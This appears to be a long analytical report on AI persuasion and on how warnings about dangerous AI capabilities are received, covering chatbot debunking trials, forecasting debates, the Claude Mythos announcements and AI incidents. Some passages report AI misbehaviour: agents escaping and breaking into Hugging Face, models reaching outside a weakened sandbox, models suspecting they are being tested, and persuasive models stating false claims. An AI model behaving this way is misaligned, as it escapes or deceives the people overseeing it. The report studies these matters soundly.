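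A bare denial contains no evidence, though, so a fact sheet is a fairer comparison. In the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, a five-turn conversation reduced conspiracy beliefs more than a fact sheet did, according to *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. The method has since worked on other new theories, as Uko (2026) describes in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

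*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, covering 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 10. Between 36 and 42 percent of this effect remained after a month, so it faded more than the change in conspiracy beliefs did.

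*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A smaller study could easily miss Hackenburg's three-point difference, so the two results may not conflict. Hackenburg's comparison also doesn't prove that the exchange itself helps, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and contained far more information than a 200-word message. Giving the AI personal details about its listener added less than half a point.

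The practical lesson for an evaluator is to find out why a skeptic doubts the verdict and address those reasons with evidence. A company could ask a hostile legislator's staff for their objections before writing its report. However, none of these trials involved an AI safety verdict. Believers in a false theory are also in one way easier to answer than critics of a laboratory, because plenty of public evidence contradicts the theory, while the evidence on a dangerous capability may be secret or may not exist.

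### How much the messenger matters

An argument should depend less on trust than a bare verdict. If a company says only that its model is dangerous, a listener has to estimate *m*, the probability that the company would have said so whether or not it was true. If the company gives reasons, the listener can weigh those too. Changing the named source should therefore matter less in a long conversation than with a bare verdict.

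Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert, but all of them were talking to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in other poorly supported claims by about 5, with no significant difference between the "AI" and "expert" groups. Only 45 percent of the "expert" group clearly wrote about the expert as a human, and 21 percent suspected an AI, but accounting for this did not change the result.

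On COVID-19, it did matter whether the partner was labeled an AI or a person. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected people to be more open with a machine but found the opposite. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when participants thought they were debating an AI and by 13.8 when they thought they were debating a person. Participants also considered the supposed human more neutral. Part of the gap may come from the analysis, which left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade, and removing them from only one group would make the drop in belief look larger there. However, the excluded people differed significantly from the others only in gender, and the result held after the researchers adjusted for that.

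DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested whether warning people about a model's political bias makes it less persuasive. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who did, a 28 percent reduction in the effect (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40). The transcripts show that warned participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more.

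Distrust of fact-checkers cut the effect of a warning label on belief by more than half, so 28 percent is encouraging. The comparison is loose because one study measured long-standing distrust and the other created distrust with a single screen of text. Still, it fits the idea that giving reasons partly makes up for a distrusted source.

### Why a persuasive explanation may still be wrong

In eight or nine minutes, participants could hardly have verified much of what the AI told them. They judged whether its claims sounded relevant and specific, and false claims can too.

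Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by their 19 models to measure how serious this problem is. Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims. Telling them to use facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive, and it worked better than storytelling or appeals to the listener's morals. But the same instruction made the most persuasive models less accurate. With a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 percent under other instructions to 62 percent. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the reply that seemed most likely to change the listener's mind. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

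Among people who initially disagreed, the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training shifted opinions by an estimated 26.5 points. It made 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 percent were inaccurate. That is six to seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both this research and the conspiracy trials, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A model pushed to produce more facts apparently runs out of true ones. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, also found that AI models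 persuaded with facts and evidence, some of it wrong. In all three countries studied, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

Using explanations to win acceptance is risky because they may persuade people even when they are wrong. In their 2024 trials, Costello and colleagues had the AI argue only against conspiracy theories, so we can't tell from those trials whether an explanation works better when it is true. Hackenburg's models persuaded people toward stances on both the left and the right. A safety report with 25 technical findings will probably convince more readers than one with 5, whether or not the other 20 are sound. An evaluator who wants to be believed only when right would do better to make only claims that an opponent can check, and to let an opponent check them before publication.

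### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought experts together to argue about catastrophic risks. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in summer 2022, specialists in particular risks debated "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The specialists put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 20 percent, according to a summary of the institute's announcement, and the superforecasters were much less worried, especially about AI. Neither side substantially changed the other's long-term estimates, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

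Poor debate might explain the earlier result, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive debate in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, published in March 2024, describes 22 participants. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were domain experts worried about AI, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks, the participants read, wrote to each other and met on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

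| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

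Many participants said the arguments had not caused even these small changes. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The two groups also agreed that very capable AI was coming and might eventually do great harm. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned experts started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and they put more faith in theoretical arguments with several steps.

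Both sides can find support in this result. One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the concerned experts rely on theory because they predict a break with history, which they can't support with precedent. Another accepted this but replied that a long argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people with a good predictive record. However, a good record of predicting events a year or two away is only weak evidence of accuracy in forecasts for 2100.

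Scholars in other fields who work together to resolve a dispute often keep their views too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of those who had tried such a collaboration reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

### Tests that both sides accept in advance

The institute also asked each side which events before 2030 would change its mind, and called these questions *cruxes*. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate itself autonomously and avoid being shut down. Skeptics who weren't persuaded by theory said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. If no evaluator found such abilities by 2030, the concerned experts would worry less, because years of progress would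 not have produced those abilities.

Even so, the institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. This is partly because a rational person's current estimate already reflects what they expect to learn. Suppose a skeptic at 0.12 percent thinks there is a 10 percent chance an evaluator will report self-replication. The report can then raise the skeptic's estimate to 1.2 percent at most, because if it would raise it further, today's estimate should already be above 0.12 percent. Only an event the skeptic considers very unlikely could bring them near 20 percent.

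The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned experts' best questions were mostly about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power. Fast progress on ordinary AI abilities, or large economic effects, would not have changed either side's views much. One of the more informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds.

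An agreed test also needs precise terms, or the two sides can disagree about whether an event meets it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the forum LessWrong asked whether the AI would only have to restart copies of itself after a shutdown or would have to break into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. A concerned expert could count the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by escaped AI agents as partial confirmation, while a skeptic could answer that the agents did not copy themselves or resist a shutdown, and that no outside evaluator had predicted or measured the ability.

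Nobody appears to have declared the replication question settled, and neither group seems to have published new forecasts as a group. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the 2023 debate in a journal. Some shorter-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. According to You On AI Field Guide, a September 2025 follow-up found that both sides had badly underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent chance to benchmark results that have since occurred. This should weaken confidence in their forecasts of AI abilities. It need not have changed their estimates of catastrophe much, because such progress was not one of the strong cruxes.

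### An evening at Harvard

A much shorter event seemed to change its audience's views much more. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments and common questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys that asked the audience, before and after the event, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded.

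The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, but people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of respondents did not change their answer. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, 9 moved up and none moved down. Of the 10 self-described experts, none moved up and 2 moved down.

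The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93 percent already agreed that the risk should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 percent, though researchers were not asked to assume that companies go unimpeded. The event therefore shows little about how disbelievers react. About 180 people attended, but only 89 completed both surveys, and those who skipped the second may have been less impressed.

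Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some people may have given a higher number because they had just heard a speaker ask for one, even though the survey was anonymous. Others may just have thought harder about the question the second time. Costello's control group also answered twice and barely changed, so that team could attribute the change in the other group to the conversation. Researchers at Harvard could have run a similar test by randomly sending half the audience to a lecture on another subject, or to one by a critic of the book.

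### Why laypeople moved further than experts

Percentages exaggerate the contrast between laypeople and experts, because a change near zero looks smaller than the same change in odds near 50 percent.

| Group | Time | Before | After | Change in odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conspiracy believers (Costello and colleagues, mean) | 8 minutes | 82% | 65% | Divided by 2.5 |
| Harvard audience (Kestin and Soares, mean) | About 1 hour | 50.5% | 56.9% | Multiplied by 1.3 |
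| AI skeptics (Forecasting Research Institute, median) | 80 hours | 0.10% | 0.12% | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| Concerned experts (Forecasting Research Institute, median) | 31 hours | 25% | 20% | Divided by 1.3 |

By this measure, the Harvard audience moved about as far as the forecasters did. The averages are rough, and a shift from 0.10 to 0.12 percent could easily be noise. Still, the averages show how much the starting point matters. If the skeptics had moved as far as the conspiracy believers, they would have ended at only about 0.25 percent. To reach the concerned group's 20 percent, they would have needed to multiply their odds by about 250.

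The conspiracy believers still changed their views the most, and in the least time. They may have had the most to learn, since many had probably never heard a detailed answer to their own evidence. The forecasters already knew most of the arguments or soon learned them, and hearing a familiar argument again adds little. The Harvard results are consistent with this, because people who already knew more about the subject shifted less. That pattern depends partly on a few people's descriptions of their own expertise, which they gave afterward.

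The disagreements also differed in kind. Facts about a past event can directly contradict a believer's evidence, but no available fact can show what AI will do by 2100. The forecasters disagreed about which precedents to use and how far to trust theory, and the skeptics said they were waiting for demonstrations.

The forecasters also heard skilled arguments from both sides, which may have partly canceled each other out, whereas the chatbot's only opponent was the believer. That makes the debate a better model of politics, where critics will respond to an AI company's explanation.

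Experts may also have more to lose by changing their minds. A believer talking privately to software can back down without anyone noticing, but the forecasters were arguing in front of colleagues, and some of the concerned experts had ties to a movement that treats AI risk as a priority. Both sides gave weight to their peers' opinions, which could reflect social pressure but could equally reflect sensible deference to people they considered well informed.

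## How warnings about dangerous AI capabilities have been received

When an AI company calls its own model dangerous, critics often bring up GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI published samples and test scores but released only a small version of the model, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Some researchers complained that outsiders could not check the claim that the full model was dangerous. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

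In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus points out that several people who helped write the 2019 announcement, including Dario Amodei, later moved to Anthropic. He accuses them of using the same tactic, "Scare, hype, release," for seven years.

Warning about a model and later releasing it is weak evidence of bad faith, because a sincerely worried developer would do the same once the danger seemed manageable. Stronger evidence would include, for example, whether the developer looked for misuse in the meantime and had said in advance what would make a release acceptable. Still, GPT-2 did little visible harm, and a listener who considers the warning a false alarm has some reason to discount later warnings from the same people.

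### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations so they could repair their software first.

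Anthropic described three flaws that developers had already fixed, one of them 27 years old. It withheld the details of unrepaired flaws because attackers could use them, but for many of these it published a *cryptographic hash*, a short string computed from a document that can't be used to recover the document. Until Anthropic publishes the details, readers can tell from the hash only that the company has written something. Once it does, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written those details by April.

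Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepted the case for a restricted release the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had turned off a standard protection in its demonstration, that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security researcher, said in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* that many smaller models were just as capable. OpenAI's chief executive made the "fear-based marketing" remark.

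Most of these objections concern whether Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models, but it could have been dangerous even if it wasn't. Later evidence supports the claim that it was dangerous more strongly than the claim that it was far ahead.

Anthropic's own test scores did little to settle how dangerous Mythos Preview was. On a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, the model scored 83.1 percent and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66.6 percent. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport called this solid incremental progress and noted that outsiders could hardly judge a model that Anthropic kept private. But the failure rate roughly halved, from 33.4 to 16.9 percent, which sounds more like a leap. Neither comparison measures how much damage the model could do. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page account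 of the model, its first for a model it was not selling. Critics had plenty to examine in it, but they couldn't rerun the tests without the model.

Repaired flaws were better evidence, because somebody outside Anthropic had to confirm them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in the Firefox browser, after an earlier scan with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Even Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called the number "extraordinary". Mozilla was collaborating with Anthropic, but its engineers had little reason to spend weeks repairing flaws that weren't real. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes them as saying they had seen no bug that "an elite human researcher" couldn't have found, so the novelty was in the speed and quantity of the discoveries.

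Outsiders have had more trouble confirming Anthropic's larger totals. After a month, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. The company had also used Mythos Preview to search open-source software and counted 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity. Security firms had assessed 1,752 of those and, by Anthropic's account, judged 90.6 percent real and 62.4 percent as severe as first thought. If the rest are similar, the true count of severe flaws is closer to 3,900.

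In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was in effect telling people "trust us". He also still denied that Mythos was better than other models at this work. After five months, the security company VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8 percent of the findings had reached the software's maintainers. Anthropic said that humans had to review each finding first and that this review was the bottleneck. That is plausible, but it means the model was producing evidence faster than anyone could check it, and people had to take the company's word for the rest.

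The UK government's tests depended less on Anthropic's word. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial system. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explained that the institute had run the same tests since 2023 and could compare models on equal terms, and that its job was not to judge Anthropic's motives.

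The institute agreed with part of the skeptics' case. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. That admission makes the positive results easier to believe, since an evaluator that wanted only to frighten people would have left it out.

A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished the company-network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the company-network simulation could be chance, but no model had finished the industrial simulation before. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*,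 the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then cut this to 4.7 months by February, and Mythos Preview then beat the faster trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also beat it, which supports the critics who doubted that Anthropic's model was unique.

About two months after the announcement, Anthropic began selling a Mythos model with added safeguards. Marcus took this as proof of a publicity stunt, since no disaster had occurred and the model was apparently no longer too dangerous to sell. But Anthropic had written in April that it hoped eventually to offer models of this class to everyone once it had better safeguards. The release was consistent with the warning, though outsiders could not easily tell whether the safeguards were good enough. The lack of a disaster is also hard to interpret, because defenders had spent those two months repairing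 software.

OpenAI's conduct changed more than the critics' opinions did. In August it joined Anthropic and more than 100 other companies in a letter warning that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter followed several breaches, including the one at Hugging Face, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. On September 1, OpenAI said that its new model, Astra, had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities. OpenAI had mocked this practice before, and may have adopted it because it decided that the danger was real or that the practice impressed investors. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street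 that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were not too risky.

### The cryptography findings

In July 2026 Anthropic published two weaknesses that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview in cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both and reports that neither affected any system in use. Other cryptographers could examine the work. If such a result is a complete break, they can run the code to see whether it succeeds. A subtler result takes experts longer to verify, even with a computer-checked proof, because someone has to check that it proves the right statement.

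In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. The companies showed no evidence for the weaknesses, and they withheld the names of the affected systems, the researchers' methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when.

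*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reconstructs the confusing week that ended with the statement. Rumors had spread that AI was close to breaking encryption. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers called impractical. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's classified systems, called for faster upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, it joined two other government bodies in saying that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared. By Saturday an American official was telling reporters that people did not need to hoard food.

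With so little information, people made opposite mistakes. Some concluded that the encryption behind banking was days or weeks from collapse. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, blamed this on an "information vacuum", since neither the companies nor the government would say whether the flaws slightly weakened a system or broke it completely. Others saw no danger. On December 1, Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, compared Anthropic to someone who phones in a bomb threat and then says there is no bomb. Walsh was right that Monday's paper posed no practical threat, but the next day the government revealed that there were other findings, which Walsh had not known about.

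Schneier had dismissed much of the Mythos announcement but took the hidden findings seriously. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, called the matter "real and important" because the NSA "does not make these sorts of statements lightly." He had seen far more evidence for Mythos, including hundreds of repaired flaws, but the December claim had a second source with the skill to check it and no shares to sell. He was judging a different claim, so this wasn't a change of mind about Mythos.

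Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the NSA was the most useful source of technical information that week, even though much of the cryptography community regards it as a malicious actor. People learned the most from instructions the agency had written for another purpose, which told operators of classified systems which algorithms to find and replace. Specialists inferred from the list which widely used system had probably weakened, though they may have been wrong. Even someone who distrusts the NSA can learn from such a list, because bad advice about protecting its own side's secrets would mainly hurt the agency itself.

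The two companies also offered their own conduct as evidence, saying they would move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. Moving early costs money, though they may also gain from looking prudent. Their separate discoveries make an honest error less likely, but do little to address the suspicion that both companies profit from alarm.

Some of those who knew more made matters worse. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told followers "do not ignore this", but then retreated to "follow the NSA guidelines" (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). The day before the government's warning, Prince had told Nolan (2026, *‘This isn’t over’*) that the week's scare was only the start. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, published one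 short statement that named no algorithms. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak publicly, with NIST speaking for the government. They could describe how serious the problem is without explaining how to exploit it, and the public would hear from people who have reputations at stake and aren't selling a product. Publishing a cryptographic hash, as Anthropic did in April, would at least have let the companies prove later what they knew and when, and zero-knowledge proofs might one day let them prove more.

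The government may prefer to restrict the research itself. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI cryptography work and wants a "first look" at future findings. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. The field has long earned trust this way, because people believe in a system that many experts have publicly failed to break. If researchers can't publish their attempts, outsiders can't tell a strong system from one with a secret weakness.

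### Whether danger sells the product

The tech critic Paris Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI agents generate press and impress potential investors, while the companies themselves pose a greater, environmental threat. Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, makes a more careful version of the charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Serazio accepts that the risks may be real and the people warning of them sincere, but argues that the warnings still serve as a sales pitch, "intentional or not". Companies worth a trillion dollars need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, in Serazio's account, and a technology that could wipe out civilization seems certain to be capable of routine tasks such as answering email.

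Some evidence fits the charge. Marcus notes that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos announcement. But investors could have been reacting to the model's abilities, which any company would advertise, rather than to the fear. The charge also fits some warnings better than others. A model that finds thousands of software flaws is valuable to anyone who wants them fixed, but it would be hard to sell a bank a model that breaks out of its test environment.

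Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, to support the reply that people outside the companies are just as worried. Over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says there is little to worry about, so running an AI company evidently doesn't force someone to spread alarm.

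This is good evidence that the general worry was not invented to sell products. It is much weaker evidence about any particular verdict, because an academic who fears extinction in the long run has not tested Mythos Preview. Marcus and Schneier doubted Anthropic's claims about one model, and a survey about humanity's future doesn't resolve those doubts.

Alexander also notes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took part in a 62-page debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and that in 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he spoke on a podcast about getting rival organizations to cooperate on safety. Because Amodei was already worried in 2013, his worry can't have come from a desire to sell shares in 2026.

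But someone who has expected dangerous AI for 13 years may be too quick to see it in an ambiguous result. Sincere conviction can therefore raise *m*, the probability that the company would have announced danger whatever its test showed, just as greed can.

Serazio is right that a sincere warning can also be useful advertising, but this matters less than it seems. If a company publicizes only the dangers that suit its marketing department, its warnings are no less credible, provided that its choice of what to publicize does not depend on whether the test results are right. Similarly, a habit of denying danger does not make an admission of danger less credible.

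The advertising value does harm if it leads the company to loosen its standard for what counts as dangerous. If the looser standard flags 95 percent of dangerous models but also 20 percent of safe ones, the likelihood ratio is 4.75, compared with 18 for the test in the earlier worked example. A listener who initially saw a 10 percent chance that the model was dangerous should then raise that estimate only to about 35 percent, instead of 67, even if nobody at the company lied. The company can therefore best answer Serazio by publishing its threshold before it runs the test and letting an outsider check whether the model crossed it.

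### Proving that the risk is low

Companies also announce that their models are acceptably safe. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one of the supporting tests. Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software, to see whether it would use files or passwords from outside. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

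Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic admitted makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A skeptic can therefore ask whether the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent reflects better behavior or better detection of tests. The comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 favors Anthropic. That model scored 3.3 percent on the same test while voicing less suspicion, so a low score evidently doesn't require unusually strong suspicion. But Opus 5.5 is a different model, so its result doesn't prove anything about Mythos 5.2.

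Even without this problem, a reassuring finding takes more evidence than an alarming one. An evaluator can show that a model is able to do something dangerous with one clear demonstration, but showing that it won't requires ruling out the behavior in every situation that nobody tried. The middle column of the table gives the highest failure rate consistent with an unbroken run of good results, at 95 percent confidence. The last column assumes that only 4 percent of the tests count, because the model suspected that the others were tests and might have behaved differently if it hadn't.

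| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | The same, if only 4% of the tests count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.25% |

A model that performs a million tasks a day would still fail 100 times a day at a failure rate of 0.01 percent. The last column is deliberately pessimistic. A model that considers the possibility of a test may behave exactly as it would have anyway. One that suspects tests everywhere may also suspect them in real use, and so behave equally well there. To find out, evaluators need to compare the model's behavior with and without the suspicion.

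A verdict of low risk also benefits the company that issues it, since it clears the way for a release. In Anthropic's account, a skeptic has most reason to believe the admission about suspicion, because it weakens the company's own conclusion.

Many people judged Anthropic by its conduct instead of its measurements. On November 18, the day before the company went public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited its February decision to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

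The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Their agreement may deserve less weight than agreement between opponents usually does, because the two groups may have had separate grievances against Anthropic. The statement concerns the company's behavior and does not dispute the 3.1 percent figure, so the statement and the low rating of Mythos 5.2 could both be right. Better test results may not reassure such critics, because they doubt that the company will respond well when a future test goes badly, and a good result today is no evidence about that.

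### Evaluations that policymakers can use

A legislator who accepts that Mythos Preview finished a 32-step simulation may still not know what to do about it. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (2025), Kevin Wei, a fellow at the think tank RAND, advises evaluators to plan for this before they choose a test. Wei recommends looking for a capability that policymakers already care about and can act on, for instance through export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention, even if it isn't the most worrying capability in isolation.

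The evaluator then has to balance realism against the resources a test requires. Wei describes a range of tests that starts with multiple-choice questions and continues through open-ended questions to long tasks that a model must complete with little or no help. The most realistic tests are controlled trials that measure how much a model improves people's performance, and these require the most money, time and expertise. A skeptical audience can easily dismiss the less realistic tests, because answering exam questions about biology is very different from making a weapon. A trial with novices is harder to dismiss, but a new model may replace the tested one before the results are ready.

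Wei warns that a policymaker may have only one minute to read a one-page summary, and that a bare number will mean nothing to them. The evaluator should connect the number to a specific account of how harm could occur, a threshold for concern, and possible remedies. Thresholds also guard against what Wei calls the "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last and nobody notices how much the danger has grown overall. The UK institute does several of these things in its account of Mythos Preview. It equates the simulation with 20 hours of human work, identifies which kinds of network are at risk, and tells organizations to install security updates and control access.

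Wei's advice is plausible, but the talk offers no evidence that reports written this way change more votes. It could also backfire with a hostile audience, because an evaluator who picks capabilities that will prompt action, and then recommends that action, looks like a campaigner. Listeners may reasonably wonder which results went unreported. RAND's evaluators reduce this suspicion by staying financially independent of industry and by testing many models on many benchmarks. They could reduce it further by listing in advance everything they intend to test and by publishing uninteresting results too.

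## How AI incidents are attributed and whether the account is accepted

To accept a warning about a model's abilities, people have to believe in a harm that hasn't happened yet. After an incident, there is a victim and usually a set of records, but somebody still has to work out which system did the damage and persuade others to accept the answer. A swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and several accounts of the attack appeared within six weeks. The writers had different records and different reasons to slant their accounts.

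### From an unknown attacker to a confession

The first account came from the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, describes how an autonomous system of AI agents got into part of the company's production infrastructure earlier that week and reached some internal data and credentials. The company had more than 17,000 logged events, enough to reconstruct what the agents did, and had reported the attack to law enforcement. But it didn't know which model powered the agents, or whether it was a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or one that anyone could download.

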